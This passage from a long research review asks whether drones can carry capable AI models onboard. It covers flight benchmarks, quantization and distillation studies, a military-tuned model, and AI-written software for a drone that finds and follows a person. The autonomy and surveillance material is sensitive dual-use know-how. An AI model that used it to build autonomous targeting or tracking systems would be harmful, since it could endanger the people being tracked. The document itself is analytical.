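NAVER's tests in a second simulator, Isaac Sim, partly support this explanation. One simulated second took about eleven real seconds to compute, so a slow answer used up very little simulated time. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 75% of 28 episodes and Claude Opus 5 in 71%, while the tuned model fell to 18%. But the tuned model also did worse on still targets, where speed matters less, so the new scene and different-looking images probably hurt it as well.

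None of the models ran on the Tello, which sent its pictures over Wi-Fi. NAVER timed the 2-billion-parameter model on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, where a 30-token answer took 0.44 seconds. The team point out that a model of this size would fit in an Orin NX's memory, but it would run more slowly there. At the 0.032 seconds per token that the VLA-AN researchers measured on that module, generating the answer alone would take about a second, which would remove much of the small model's speed advantage over GPT-5.

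A small model that runs quickly on a server can run slowly on a drone. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) ran the same 256-million-parameter vision-language model on a Jetson and on a server. Each request took 2.76 seconds on the Jetson and 0.72 seconds on the server, excluding network time.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested identical model files on a Mac and a Qualcomm robotics board, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. The board was about 12 times slower. One model scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but about one in nine of its answers differed between the two. When the researchers reran a sample of those questions, each machine's answers stayed the same every time, so the differences came from how the machines compute and not from chance.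 Nobody has measured how often such a difference would alter a real flight, but a model that passes on a workstation still needs testing on the drone's own chip.

### The same models on two computers

Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) at the Technological University of Uruguay studied delay in simulated drone flights by running three vision-language models on a desktop GPU and then on a laptop GPU (*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*). A conventional controller followed lines and gates, adjusting the drone's steering 30 to 50 times per second, and asked the model for advice every 5 to 30 seconds. The controller discarded any answer that was not in the required format.

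The corridor allowed an error of about 2.5 metres, and the drone flew at 0.5 metres per second. By the delay formula, an answer that takes more than 5 seconds may come too late.

| Model | Computer | Mean delay | Largest error | Valid answers | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream, 1.8 billion | Desktop | 0.7 s | 0.8 m | 14.5% | 95% |
| Moondream, 1.8 billion | Laptop | 2.4 s | 0.8 m | 16.5% | 80% |
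| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion | Desktop | 3.3 s | 0.8 m | 99.5% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion | Laptop | 11.5 s | 14.6 m | 99.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | Desktop | 3.3 s | 0.8 m | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | Laptop | 31.4 s | 35.2 m | 100% | 31.2% |

The 11-billion-parameter model gave perfectly formatted answers on both machines, but its success rate fell from 100% to 31.2% when those answers took ten times as long. The 31.2% doesn't fit the planned 30 runs per model on each computer, since no whole number out of 30 gives that percentage. Late advice may also have steered the drone off course, since in 31.4 seconds at 0.5 metres per second it would travel only about 16 metres, less than half the largest error.

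This is weaker evidence about drones than it looks, because the laptop GPU had only 6 gigabytes of memory. The 11-billion-parameter model's weights take up 5.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and Sodre and colleagues blame the delay mainly on the computer having to fetch data from slower memory. An Orin NX has 16 gigabytes. At the speeds the VLA-AN researchers measured, it would write a 30-token answer with a model of this size in roughly 5 seconds, plus the time to process the image. That is close to the calculated limit and far below 31 seconds. The test shows what happens when a model doesn't fit in the computer's fast memory, but 11 billion parameters may not be too many for a drone.

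The smallest model's result matters more for the hardware argument. On the laptop, only 16.5% of its answers were valid, yet the drone completed 80% of its missions, so the conventional controller must have done most of the flying. But without any model, the controller failed every mission under visual stress, so a few usable answers seem to have been enough to get the drone past the places where it would otherwise get stuck. The system also slowed the drone while it waited for advice, which may explain some of the improvement. Sodre and colleagues report no run in which the controller slowed down without receiving advice.

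### From flying to commanding

In another part of DroneCATS, each model directed a team of four simulated drones, which comes closer to mission-level autonomy. A separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew each drone. The commanding model received all four camera views and a map, and sent each copy a written order. The easy task was to find a car by its number plate, and the medium task was to find a matching sign at the end of one of four corridors. In the hard task, the drones had to find three numbers, and then one drone had to fly down the corridor marked with their sum.

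Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 93.3% of its 30 episodes as commander, while the tuned 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 3.3%, or one episode. The contrast with their real flights suggests that a small model can do target-level work but not mission-level work. The size of the gap is misleading, though, because training the small model to fly apparently damaged its ability to command. The same model scored 33.3% before its fine-tuning, and the untuned Qwen3.5-2B scored 50%. The tuned model typically sent a single order for the whole fleet.

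The pilots did better than 50% when NAVER let them act on the original instruction with no commander, succeeding in 17 of 30 episodes, or 57%. Every open-weight commander did worse, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen at 53.3%. The differences are uncertain with so few episodes, but there is no sign that the smaller commanders helped.

The hard task separated the models most clearly. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten episodes and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in four. No other model succeeded in more than one, the same number the pilots managed alone. GPT-5 was among these models, so being a large model in a data centre did not guarantee success. When NAVER repeated the task with two real drones and six flights per commander, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one.

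The hard task gives the best support of all these tests for the mission-level claim. The commander had to divide a search, collect what each drone read and send new orders based on the total, and no model of 27 billion parameters or fewer could do this reliably. But NAVER did not train a small model for this role. Fine-tuning had taken a model from 0% to 31.2% as a pilot, and similar training might help a commander too. The commander also doesn't have to be on a drone. The tuned small model worked well as a pilot when Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the orders. Its teams found the right car in 90% of episodes and the right sign in 50%, though they never solved the hard task.

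Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, found a similar gap in missions that involve no camera images. Their models choose from 98 functions that either give the drone an order, such as to climb or land, or report its state. On six routine missions in simulation, including flying a 60-metre square, eleven hosted models passed between 75.9% and 100% of their trials with the ArduPilot autopilot. Three open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop, each passed only one or two of eight missions.

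Ramos Silva and Burke suspected that the descriptions of all 98 functions, about 23,000 tokens, were overloading the small models. They cut the list to 25 functions and flew 15 trials per model. One model improved from 2 successes to 8, another fell from 4 to 2, and the third failed every time with either list. They concluded that the main problem was the models' own errors.

A plain script with no AI model passed all the routine missions and flew them faster. A long flight with many steps therefore needs very little computing if someone has written the steps in advance. The hosted models were useful when the instruction left something out. In one such mission, they had to look up the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return, and they passed 37 of 51 trials.

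Small models also do better when people write out the choices, because choosing from a list that contains the right answer is much easier than coming up with a plan. Each question that Michelson and colleagues used describes a situation, such as a search in strong wind with a low battery, and offers seven possible actions for the drone. A 4-billion-parameter model built to choose among listed options scored 77.65% on the Mac. In earlier tests by the makers of the question set, the best large model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 83.55%. The two tests used slightly different scoring, but a gap of about six points is small compared with the one in DroneCATS's hard task.

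### Small models on real onboard hardware

In the system that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, a half-billion-parameter language model determines only whether a new kind of object moves and how much room to give it. The model runs on an Orin NX and takes about 0.8 seconds to do this. Before each query, the software looks up relevant entries in a small onboard collection of safety notes and adds them to the prompt. A formal grammar then blocks any output other than those two values.

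Conventional code does everything else. It uses a depth camera to locate each object, keeps the object on the map for three seconds after it disappears from view, plans a path with the required clearance and controls the motors. Cai and colleagues divided the work this way because small models are poor at geometry.

In simulated landings with a person walking near the landing pad, the drone landed safely in 34% of trials without a language model. Adding a language model without the safety notes reduced that to 6%, because the model often gave false or badly formatted answers. The full system reached 96%, so the small model made landings safer only with the support around it.

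It is less clear how much the language model itself contributes, because Cai and colleagues have not yet compared it with a fixed table of clearances for people, cars and trucks. They measured the model's speed on the Orin NX but ran all the landings and street flights in simulation.

The VLA-AN researchers have gone much further in real flight. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026), Wu, Zhu and colleagues let a small vision-language model choose where the drone goes and run every calculation on an Orin NX. Conventional software turns each choice into a safe path. If the target is out of sight, the drone turns a full circle, and if that fails, it searches where the model infers the target might be. The drone completed 91 of 101 real tasks in places such as homes, offices and parks. About a tenth of the tasks had several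 steps, such as approaching a door, searching for a yellow pillow and then hovering in front of a refrigerator. Typical failures involved counting, such as finding the fifth tree in a row, or small objects, such as a spoon.

In simulation, this system also beat frontier models. On Wu and colleagues' indoor test set, it succeeded in 92.7% of tasks, against 42.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.3% for ChatGPT 5.2. On AerialVLN, an outdoor set they kept out of training, the figures were 78.2%, 31.6% and 21.1%. The comparison favors their model, which they trained on about 4 million examples, while the others had no training for the task. But it also shows that training can greatly improve a small model. Without this training, a 4-billion-parameter model from the family they built on scored 29.2% on the indoor set. The system also relied on ordinary code to keep track of steps. Without that code, its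 success rate on tasks with three or more steps fell from 88.0% to 57.4%.

In *OnFly*, Zheng, Ban and colleagues (2026) also flew a drone with an Orin NX on four real tasks, including following a pedestrian along a roughly circular route. These flights were demonstrations, so they add little evidence about reliability.

### The test that is still missing

Together, these results refute nearly all of the target-level claim. A drone can carry a model that finds and reaches a target described in words, at least at modest speed and when nothing is trying to hide. The evidence against the mission-level claim is weaker. Small models can follow stated steps and even search for something out of view, but only some frontier models have reliably combined scattered information and redirected several drones. The tests provide little evidence about general agency, because even the hardest has a single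 goal and takes a few minutes.

No study has yet flown the same missions with every model running on the hardware it would really use. DroneCATS compares ten models but runs none of them on the drone. Sodre and colleagues varied the computer but used a laptop and a simulator. Wu and colleagues flew with real onboard hardware and timed models with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters on it, but they don't report how often each size succeeded in the air.

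A better test would use one airframe and the same conventional flight software for every model. Models with up to about 7 billion parameters would run on an Orin NX, and larger ones on a bigger module whose added weight would shorten the drone's flight time. Frontier models would connect to the drone over a real radio link that sometimes fails. All the small models would receive the same training for the task. Targets would move at walking pace or faster, and a false report of arrival would count as a failure. The missions would range from approaching one object to changing a plan halfway through.

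It would also take many more flights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 55% versus 45%, researchers would need about 390 flights per model, compared with NAVER's 20. If every flight lasted NAVER's limit of 150 seconds, the flights would take about 16 hours per model.

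## Experiments on shrinking models to fit

NAVER's small models may have failed to command a team of drones because they had too few parameters, or because nobody had yet made a small model good at commanding. Research on compression helps distinguish these explanations. Engineers can get more ability out of a chip by storing a large model's weights in fewer bits, training a small model on a larger one's answers, or training a small model for a single job. Before the flight, they can also have a large model write ordinary software that runs without the model.

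### How rounding works and what it damages

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. Software splits the weights into groups, often of 128, and stores one more precise number per group, the scale, which turns the whole numbers back into weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give this rule:

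scale = largest weight in the group, ignoring minus signs ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

rounded weight = scale × whole number nearest to (weight ÷ scale)

Take a group of four weights: −0.80, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.04. At 4 bits the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8, or 0.10. The computer stores −8, 3, 1 and 0 and reads them back as −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. With fewer bits the grid gets coarser:

| Original weight | At 4 bits (scale 0.10) | At 3 bits (scale 0.20) | At 2 bits (scale 0.40) |
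|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average error is about a quarter of the scale, so both double with every bit removed. One unusually large weight also raises the average error for its whole group, because the group's grid has to stretch to include it.

A rounding error matters more when the weight multiplies a larger input. If the 0.14 weight receives inputs of around 50 and the others receive inputs of around 1, its rounding error of 0.04 shifts the result by 2, while the other errors shift it by 0.04 at most. Lin and colleagues' method runs sample text through the model to find weights with large inputs. It might double such a weight before rounding and halve its input to compensate. The doubled weight of 0.28 rounds to 0.30, which has the same effect on the halved input as a weight of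 0.15 on the original, so the error in the result drops from 2 to 0.5.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding to 3 bits raised it from 10.86 to 23.54. Leaving 1% of the weights unrounded lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the weights with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose the largest weights. Doubling the weights with the largest inputs before rounding gave 11.92, with every weight still at 3 bits. Multiplying them by four did slightly worse, because the enlarged weights widened the rounding steps for more of their neighbours.

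Rounding parameters to fewer bits saves a limited amount of memory. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 2.5 fits 1.6 times as many parameters into the same memory, and a trillion-parameter model is too big for the Orin NX even at 1 bit per parameter.

### Agents at 4 bits

Most compression studies test models on text prediction or exam questions. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested compressed models as agents, which call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Rounding to 4 bits reduced performance by 1 to 3% on using tools and breaking a job into steps, and by 10 to 15% on a harder group of tasks that included simulated science experiments, text adventures and planning puzzles.

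Rounding hurt the smallest models most. On some tasks that need careful reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter model lost up to half its score, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family lost nothing. For a drone designer, the useful comparison is between models that take up the same memory. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about as much as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and Dong and colleagues found that the larger, rounded model was better at planning workflows. With much less memory than that, small models at full precision generally did better.

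Later studies of newer models found almost no loss in final scores at 4 bits, but considerable changes in how the models reached them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them run and revise their programs. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the largest model fell from 13.9% to about 11%, and a test of this size could easily miss a real loss that large. With one rounding method, the smallest model's total fell only from 27 solutions at 16 bits to 25 at 4 bits. However, it found 17 of its solutions without running any code at 16 bits, and none that way at 4 bits.

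When a model can try again after a mistake, compression can cause many more mistakes with little effect on its success rate. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, had models act as support staff for a phone company, with a second model playing the customer. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, succeeded in 66.7% of 456 conversations at 16 bits and in 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were attempts to operate the customer's phone, for example to switch airplane mode, which only the customer could do. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes less often.

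The score stayed flat because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and colleagues reanalyzed the logs and counted every conversation with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They did not rerun the test under the stricter rule. One other model, Qwen-3.6-27B, showed no such gap because it had rarely called the wrong tools. The damage was also easy to repair. When the software added a reminder of the available tools after each failed call, Gemma's wrong calls fell to 2.9% and its 4-bit score rose to 71.3%.

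Drones often have fewer chances to recover from a mistake than a support agent does. So if compressing a model doesn't lower its score on a test of office tasks that leaves room for mistakes, that is only weak evidence that the compressed model can fly a drone safely.

Results for small models also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit version scored anywhere from 50 points higher to 35 points lower than the 8-bit version, depending on the prompt. Studies that use a single prompt therefore deserve less weight than their sample sizes suggest.

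### Whether long tasks suffer more

Simple arithmetic suggests that rounding a model's weights should hurt long tasks more than short ones. Suppose rounding lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, and one mistake ruins the task. The success rate then falls from 95% to 90% on a ten-step task and from 47% to 22% on a 150-step task.

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on short mathematics problems from the AIME competition and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming jobs that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. One existing 3-bit version scored almost as well as the original in mathematics but completed only 63% as many programming jobs. When Kim rounded the model's weights differently, the gap disappeared at 3 bits and even at 2.5.

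| Version | Bits per weight | File size | AIME score | DeepSWE jobs solved, compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 55.6 GB | 97.7% | 100% |
| Existing 3-bit version | 3.0 | not given | 96.9% | 63% |
| Kim's version | 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 98.3% | 107% |
| Kim's version | 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 96.5% | 105% |
| Kim's version | 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 86.0% | 75% |

Many rounding methods use short pieces of web text to determine which errors matter. Kim used recordings of the original model working as an agent and counted only errors in the words the model wrote, leaving out the long files and tool outputs it read. The method also gave more bits to the parts of the network that rounding hurt most. This suggests that much of the older version's loss probably came from how its makers rounded the model, and that 3 bits can be enough for long tasks.

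Kim's results cover only one model, with a single attempt at each job, and the difference between 47 jobs solved and the original's 44 is well within chance. The figure for the existing version also comes from another group's test, which used different agent software. Still, Kim's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low precision must hurt performance on long tasks.

Models seem to need some minimum precision to work, though that minimum varies. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on Polish instructions that required up to six calls to weather tools. The performance of all three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, with the best model falling from 71.6% of tasks to 4.5%. Kim's 2-bit model kept three-quarters of its programming ability, so a larger model, a better rounding method or both can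 reduce the loss.

Jang and colleagues separate three things that people mean by a long task: it requires many decisions, it allows many mistakes, or it runs long because the agent keeps having to fix its mistakes. More decisions give rounding errors more chances to matter, while a generous allowance for mistakes hides those errors. The arithmetic above includes only the number of decisions, so it exaggerates the loss for agents that can recover. For a drone, the number of decisions it cannot undo probably matters more than how long the mission lasts.

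Kim's 2.5-bit file would leave more than 7 gigabytes of memory free on an Orin NX, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for a 4-bit version. But long agent sessions also need a large cache, and Kim lists fitting them onto 16-gigabyte processors as future work. The Orin NX could generate at most 12 tokens per second with this model, according to the bandwidth formula, while Kim measured 99 on a workstation processor. A job of 150 tool calls on the Orin NX could easily take longer than the example quadrotor's 19-minute flight, so speed is now as much of an obstacle as memory for a model of this size.

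### When a robot acts on its own errors

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next. Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Quantizing in the Loop*, using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rounding methods usually tune these models on recordings of successful demonstrations. A 2-bit model moves slightly differently from the original, which brings the arm into a position the recordings never covered. Rounding errors can be much larger there, so the arm strays further. In one example, the original model opened a drawer, while the 2-bit version reached for the wrong one and stalled.

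Chen and colleagues let the 2-bit model act in 256 simulated runs. They then rounded the original model again, using the positions the 2-bit model had reached, and briefly retrained a small part of the result. In simulations with altered camera angles and starting positions, the original succeeded 61.8% of the time, their 2-bit version 60.4% and the best earlier 2-bit method 55.9%. With another model on a real robot arm, the original succeeded in 59 of 75 trials and the 2-bit version in 58.

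Shrinking a model can also cause losses that don't show up in familiar conditions. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) reports more than 180,000 episodes, nearly all using four robot models or their 8-, 4- and 3-bit versions. Most 4-bit versions did as well as the originals on standard tasks, but some of these lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points when lighting, camera angle or object positions changed.

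The robot studies differ on whether shrinking a model hurts long tasks most. Bukhari and colleagues found that reducing one model to 3 bits lowered its score on long tasks from 93.8% to 87.0%, but its overall score by only 2.5 points. *AGQ* (2026) reports that a different robot model lost 3.7 points on long tasks at 3 bits, but 11.2 on a set that tests spatial relationships. Long tasks often suffer more, but the kind of skill involved can matter more than the number of steps.

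A robot model can also work at very low precision if its developers design it that way from the start. *BitVLA* (2025) describes a model trained with 1-bit weights that performed about as well as a larger 4-bit model while using less than a third of the memory. *ActQuant* (2026) instead rounds the numbers in an existing model, and is one of the methods that Bukhari and colleagues tested. It reports 75.0% success on a real arm at 3 bits, compared with 77.5% for the original model, while memory fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 2.7.

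Shrinking these models does not always make them faster. On a Jetson AGX Thor, every 4-bit version that Bukhari and colleagues timed was slower than its 16-bit original, by up to 1.9 times. One of their models takes in the whole image and instruction in a single pass, so arithmetic limits its speed in that step more than memory bandwidth. Bandwidth does limit the part that generates its movements, but the rounding methods they tested left that part at 16 bits. The bandwidth formula, which works well for models that write one token at a time, therefore works poorly for models like this.

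### Training a small model to copy a large one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a drone's log reads "battery at 12%, so the drone should", and the teacher gives "return" a probability of 70%, "land" 25% and "continue" 5%. Ordinary training text contains only the word that someone happened to write. A student that copies all three probabilities also learns that landing is a sensible second choice and carrying on is a bad one. Training reduces this measure of the difference:

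loss = sum over possible words of teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student assigns the three words probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, the loss is 0.34. The loss falls to zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly. In a simpler version of distillation, the teacher generates many answers and the student trains on the text.

Either way, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs only on the kinds of examples its developers choose. It also has fewer parameters than the teacher, so improving at one task may leave less capacity for another.

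Dong and colleagues found that small models DeepSeek had trained on text from its reasoning model R1 were much worse at using tools and planning than ordinary models. One with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.6% on tool use, compared with 70% for an ordinary model of the same size and family. On planning puzzles, it got 1% of the way to the goal, compared with 33% for the ordinary model. A 3-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on R1's text reached 23%, even when compressed to 4 bits.

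They suggest that R1 had little training in using tools, and that the student lost these skills as it gained mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek also started from a mathematics-specialised version of the ordinary model, so some of the loss may have occurred before distillation. The result shows that distillation can copy the wrong things, but not that small models can't learn to plan.

A student trained to copy its parent more broadly can still follow instructions less precisely. Prejzner tested, among other models, a 7-billion-parameter student made from an 11-billion-parameter parent by removing parts of the network and then distilling. Six tasks told the model to use the first city in a list that was not in order of distance. At 8 bits, the parent got all six right and the student got none. Six tasks are very few, but a drone told to take the first marked landing pad needs to follow instructions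 just as literally.

Fine-tuning a model for a single job involves a similar trade-off. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that fine-tuning made a 2-billion-parameter model a passable pilot but ruined its performance as a commander.

### EdgeRunner 20B

The company EdgeRunner AI has made the boldest claim for a specialised small model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, October 2025) reported that its model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading frontier model, on most of the company's military tests. The model is based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters, most of them stored at 4.25 bits each, and can run in 16 gigabytes of memory (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The weights take up nearly 14 of those gigabytes, so the model suits a laptop or a large ground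 robot better than a small drone.

FitzGerald and colleagues used language models to turn military documents into 1.6 million questions and answers, then trained gpt-oss-20b on them to make EdgeRunner 20B. They compared it with GPT-5 on questions about infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, running each model at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

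A tie here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, which counted as a tie because the test has just 142 questions. That was the only test that a person wrote from scratch. For the other three, FitzGerald and colleagues used a version of the process that had produced their training data, so these tests may favour EdgeRunner 20B's style of answer. They did remove overlapping questions, and army officers checked the results.

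The company sells the system that runs this model, and it keeps the test questions secret for security reasons. Another language model graded the answers. More importantly for drones, the tests measured only written answers. Correct answers about how to treat a wound or plan a patrol don't show that the model can do either, or that it can detect when a plan is failing.

The study is better evidence that a small model can learn a large body of specialist knowledge without losing much else. On six general tests at three effort levels, the tuned model did significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 comparisons. But those tests were also mostly exam questions, so they could not have revealed the kind of damage seen in NAVER's pilot. FitzGerald and colleagues also tried adding reasoning written by a larger model to the training data, which made their model worse every time.

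### Leaving the large model at home

At design time, before a machine sets off, developers can use any computer to write and test its software. But at run time the machine can use only the computer it carries, unless it has a connection. Compression is meant to make a large model fit on that onboard chip. Alternatively, developers can use the large model only at design time and load the software it produces onto the drone.

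That product can be tiny. Many drones steer with a PID controller, which calculates each correction from the current error, the error built up so far and how fast the error is changing:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

Choosing good values for P, I and D can take a skilled engineer many trials. After that, the drone needs to store three numbers and do a few multiplications per update, which almost any chip can do.

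Holder, an aerospace engineer, tested whether AI models could do this kind of work in a 2026 benchmark called DroneBench. The tasks included experimenting with an unknown system and designing a controller for it, estimating a simulated drone's position from patchy sensor data, steering the drone to a target even if its weight differed from the expected value by 10%, and training a 7-billion-parameter vision model to follow arrows in pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 managed each task at least once, and recent models succeeded more than half the time overall. Most of the tasks had taken Holder an hour or two. All the tests were in software, and Holder ran the expensive vision task only once per model.

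AI-written software has flown on a very small computer. For *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had commercial models write a complete drone control station over about two weeks, then ran it on a Raspberry Pi aboard a real drone. The software showed the drone on a map, sent it to chosen points and handled take-off and landing. The models did not write the firmware that keeps the drone level or any image recognition software, which Burke judged to be beyond them in 2025.

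### Project Pilot

Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, carried out in 2026 with the testing company Andon Labs, applied this approach to a surveillance task. A quadrotor had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs built a benchmark, Drone-Bench, which is unrelated to Holder's despite the name. It splits the job into five pieces of software for AI models to write:

- **Reconstruct:** turn videos of the office into a 3D model and then a map of obstacles.
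- **Localize:** work out where the drone is on that map from its camera view.
- **Navigate:** plan a route between rooms and fly it, checking the position along the way.
- **Detect:** find the person in the video from a photograph of their face.
- **Follow:** keep the person in the centre of the picture at a steady distance.

As a baseline, Andon's staff wrote programs with the help of coding agents, and these completed the whole task on the real drone. Andon then tested 15 models from three developers in simulation. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the baseline on four of the task's five parts in at least one of ten runs, but on only three when its runs were averaged. Its map-making reached about 47% of the baseline.

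On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's did. But it could not fly the drone from one room to another, because errors in its map carried over into localization and navigation. In one flight, the drone headed for what the map showed as a doorway and flew into a wall.

Andon Labs had considered letting the model steer directly by choosing a move, such as "go forward 3m", at every step. It said in the LessWrong discussion *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* that this was far too slow to follow anyone and that the models were bad at it. Having the models write software avoided both problems, since the finished programs could react without waiting for a large model.

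The drone's chip limits what can run in flight, but as large models improve, they can write better detectors, controllers and search routines for the same chip. Anthropic does not report which computer ran the programs during the flights, so *Project Pilot* does not by itself prove that they fit on a drone. But small modules can easily handle detection and tracking, as Wang and colleagues' weed detectors showed.

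The crash also shows a weakness of preparing everything in advance. Fable 5 had videos of the building, but its mistake still went undetected until the drone hit the wall. A drone sent somewhere nobody has filmed would have to make its own map, and its software could respond only to problems the large model had prepared it for. Anthropic tested only slow flight on one floor of one office, with few people around.

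### Which abilities survive

The evidence is strongest for narrow skills that developers train for. Compressed models have handled objects almost as successfully as the full-size versions, in large simulated tests and on real robot arms, and Wu and colleagues' small model found its targets in real flights. Writing software at design time adds to these skills without putting a larger model on the chip. Limiting onboard computing is therefore a poor way to prevent target-level autonomy, and better rounding methods will not make it more effective.

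A model's ability to use tools over many steps holds up fairly well when the model is rounded to 4 bits, and Kim's results suggest that it can hold up at 2.5 bits. I have moderate confidence in this, since the tests allow plenty of mistakes and involve computers rather than aircraft.

Breadth and planning in new situations survive shrinking less well, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It comes largely from small models of 2024 and 2025 and from distilled models whose developers had other goals. No experiment covered here deliberately distilled a frontier model's planning ability into a few billion parameters and then tested the result on unfamiliar missions, so the failures of today's small models as mission commanders support the mission-level claim only weakly. The general-agency claim has stronger support, because rounding a frontier model's weights is not enough on its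 own to make it fit, and distillation has not yet preserved the full range of its abilities.

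## Measurements of remote links and shared computing

Engineers cannot yet shrink a frontier model enough to fit on a small drone, but a drone with a good enough connection can use one running in a data centre. How good the connection has to be depends on whether the model steers the drone continuously, sends it occasional orders, or finishes its work before the drone takes off.

### Three ways to borrow a model

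Continuous piloting is the most demanding use of a remote link. The drone sends a stream of pictures, and a remote person or model replies with steering commands. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) cites a strict requirement of less than 100 milliseconds' delay in each direction and 99.9% reliability. *CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a 224-by-224-pixel picture as 48 kilobytes in greyscale and 120 in colour, so sending ten a second takes 3.8 to 9.6 megabits per second. Video compression can reduce this considerably. If replies take seconds, the drone can only make short, separate moves and loses moving targets, as happened with Gemini in NAVER's real flights.

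Occasional instructions need much less bandwidth. An onboard program flies the drone and avoids obstacles, while the remote model decides only what to do next, as the frontier models did when they commanded teams in DroneCATS. One 100-kilobyte picture per minute averages 13 kilobits per second, and a written report needs far less. A delay of several seconds seldom matters if the onboard program can keep the drone safe in the meantime.

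Planning before departure needs no link in flight. A large model can write the route or the software on the ground, as in *Project Pilot*, and the base can use whatever connection it has. Copying 3.5 gigabytes of model weights onto a drone takes less than five minutes at 100 megabits per second, and even an hour would usually be fast enough.

| Pattern | What crosses the link | Data | Tolerable delay | If the link fails in flight |
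|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous piloting | Pictures out, steering back | About 4–10 megabits per second, less with video compression | Under 0.1 s each way | The drone stops or onboard software takes over |
| Occasional instructions | A picture or short report out, an order back | Under 1 kilobyte to about 1 megabyte per exchange | Seconds to minutes | The drone carries on with its last order |
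| Planning before departure | Maps, programs, model weights | Up to several gigabytes, once | Hours | Nothing changes |

### A picture over a slow radio

Cai and colleagues ruled out a hosted model for their drone with a short calculation. Their field radio uploads about 100 kilobits per second, and they put one 384-by-384-pixel photograph at about 800 kilobits:

800 kilobits ÷ 100 kilobits per second = 8 seconds

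Three hosted OpenAI models then took 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer, with occasional waits of more than 4.7 seconds. The total delay is about 10 seconds, compared with 0.79 seconds for the small language model on the drone.

The radio causes most of this delay, and a designer could reduce it by compressing the picture more. Eight hundred kilobits is more than 5 bits per pixel, which is a lot for such a small picture. At 1 bit per pixel, which usually leaves a photograph readable, the upload would take 1.5 seconds. Even with a perfect link, the hosted models would be slower than the onboard one, because they took at least twice as long just to produce the answer.

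But speed matters less in this system than the calculation suggests. The drone rarely consults its language model, which reads a caption of about 30 tokens instead of the photograph. The caption is roughly 150 bytes, which the same slow radio could send in about 12 milliseconds. A hosted language model, which could be hundreds of times larger than the one on board, could then answer in two or three seconds. The calculation is a good argument against steering a drone by sending photographs over a slow radio, but it doesn't rule out sending occasional instructions that way.

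### Dividing one model between a drone and a server

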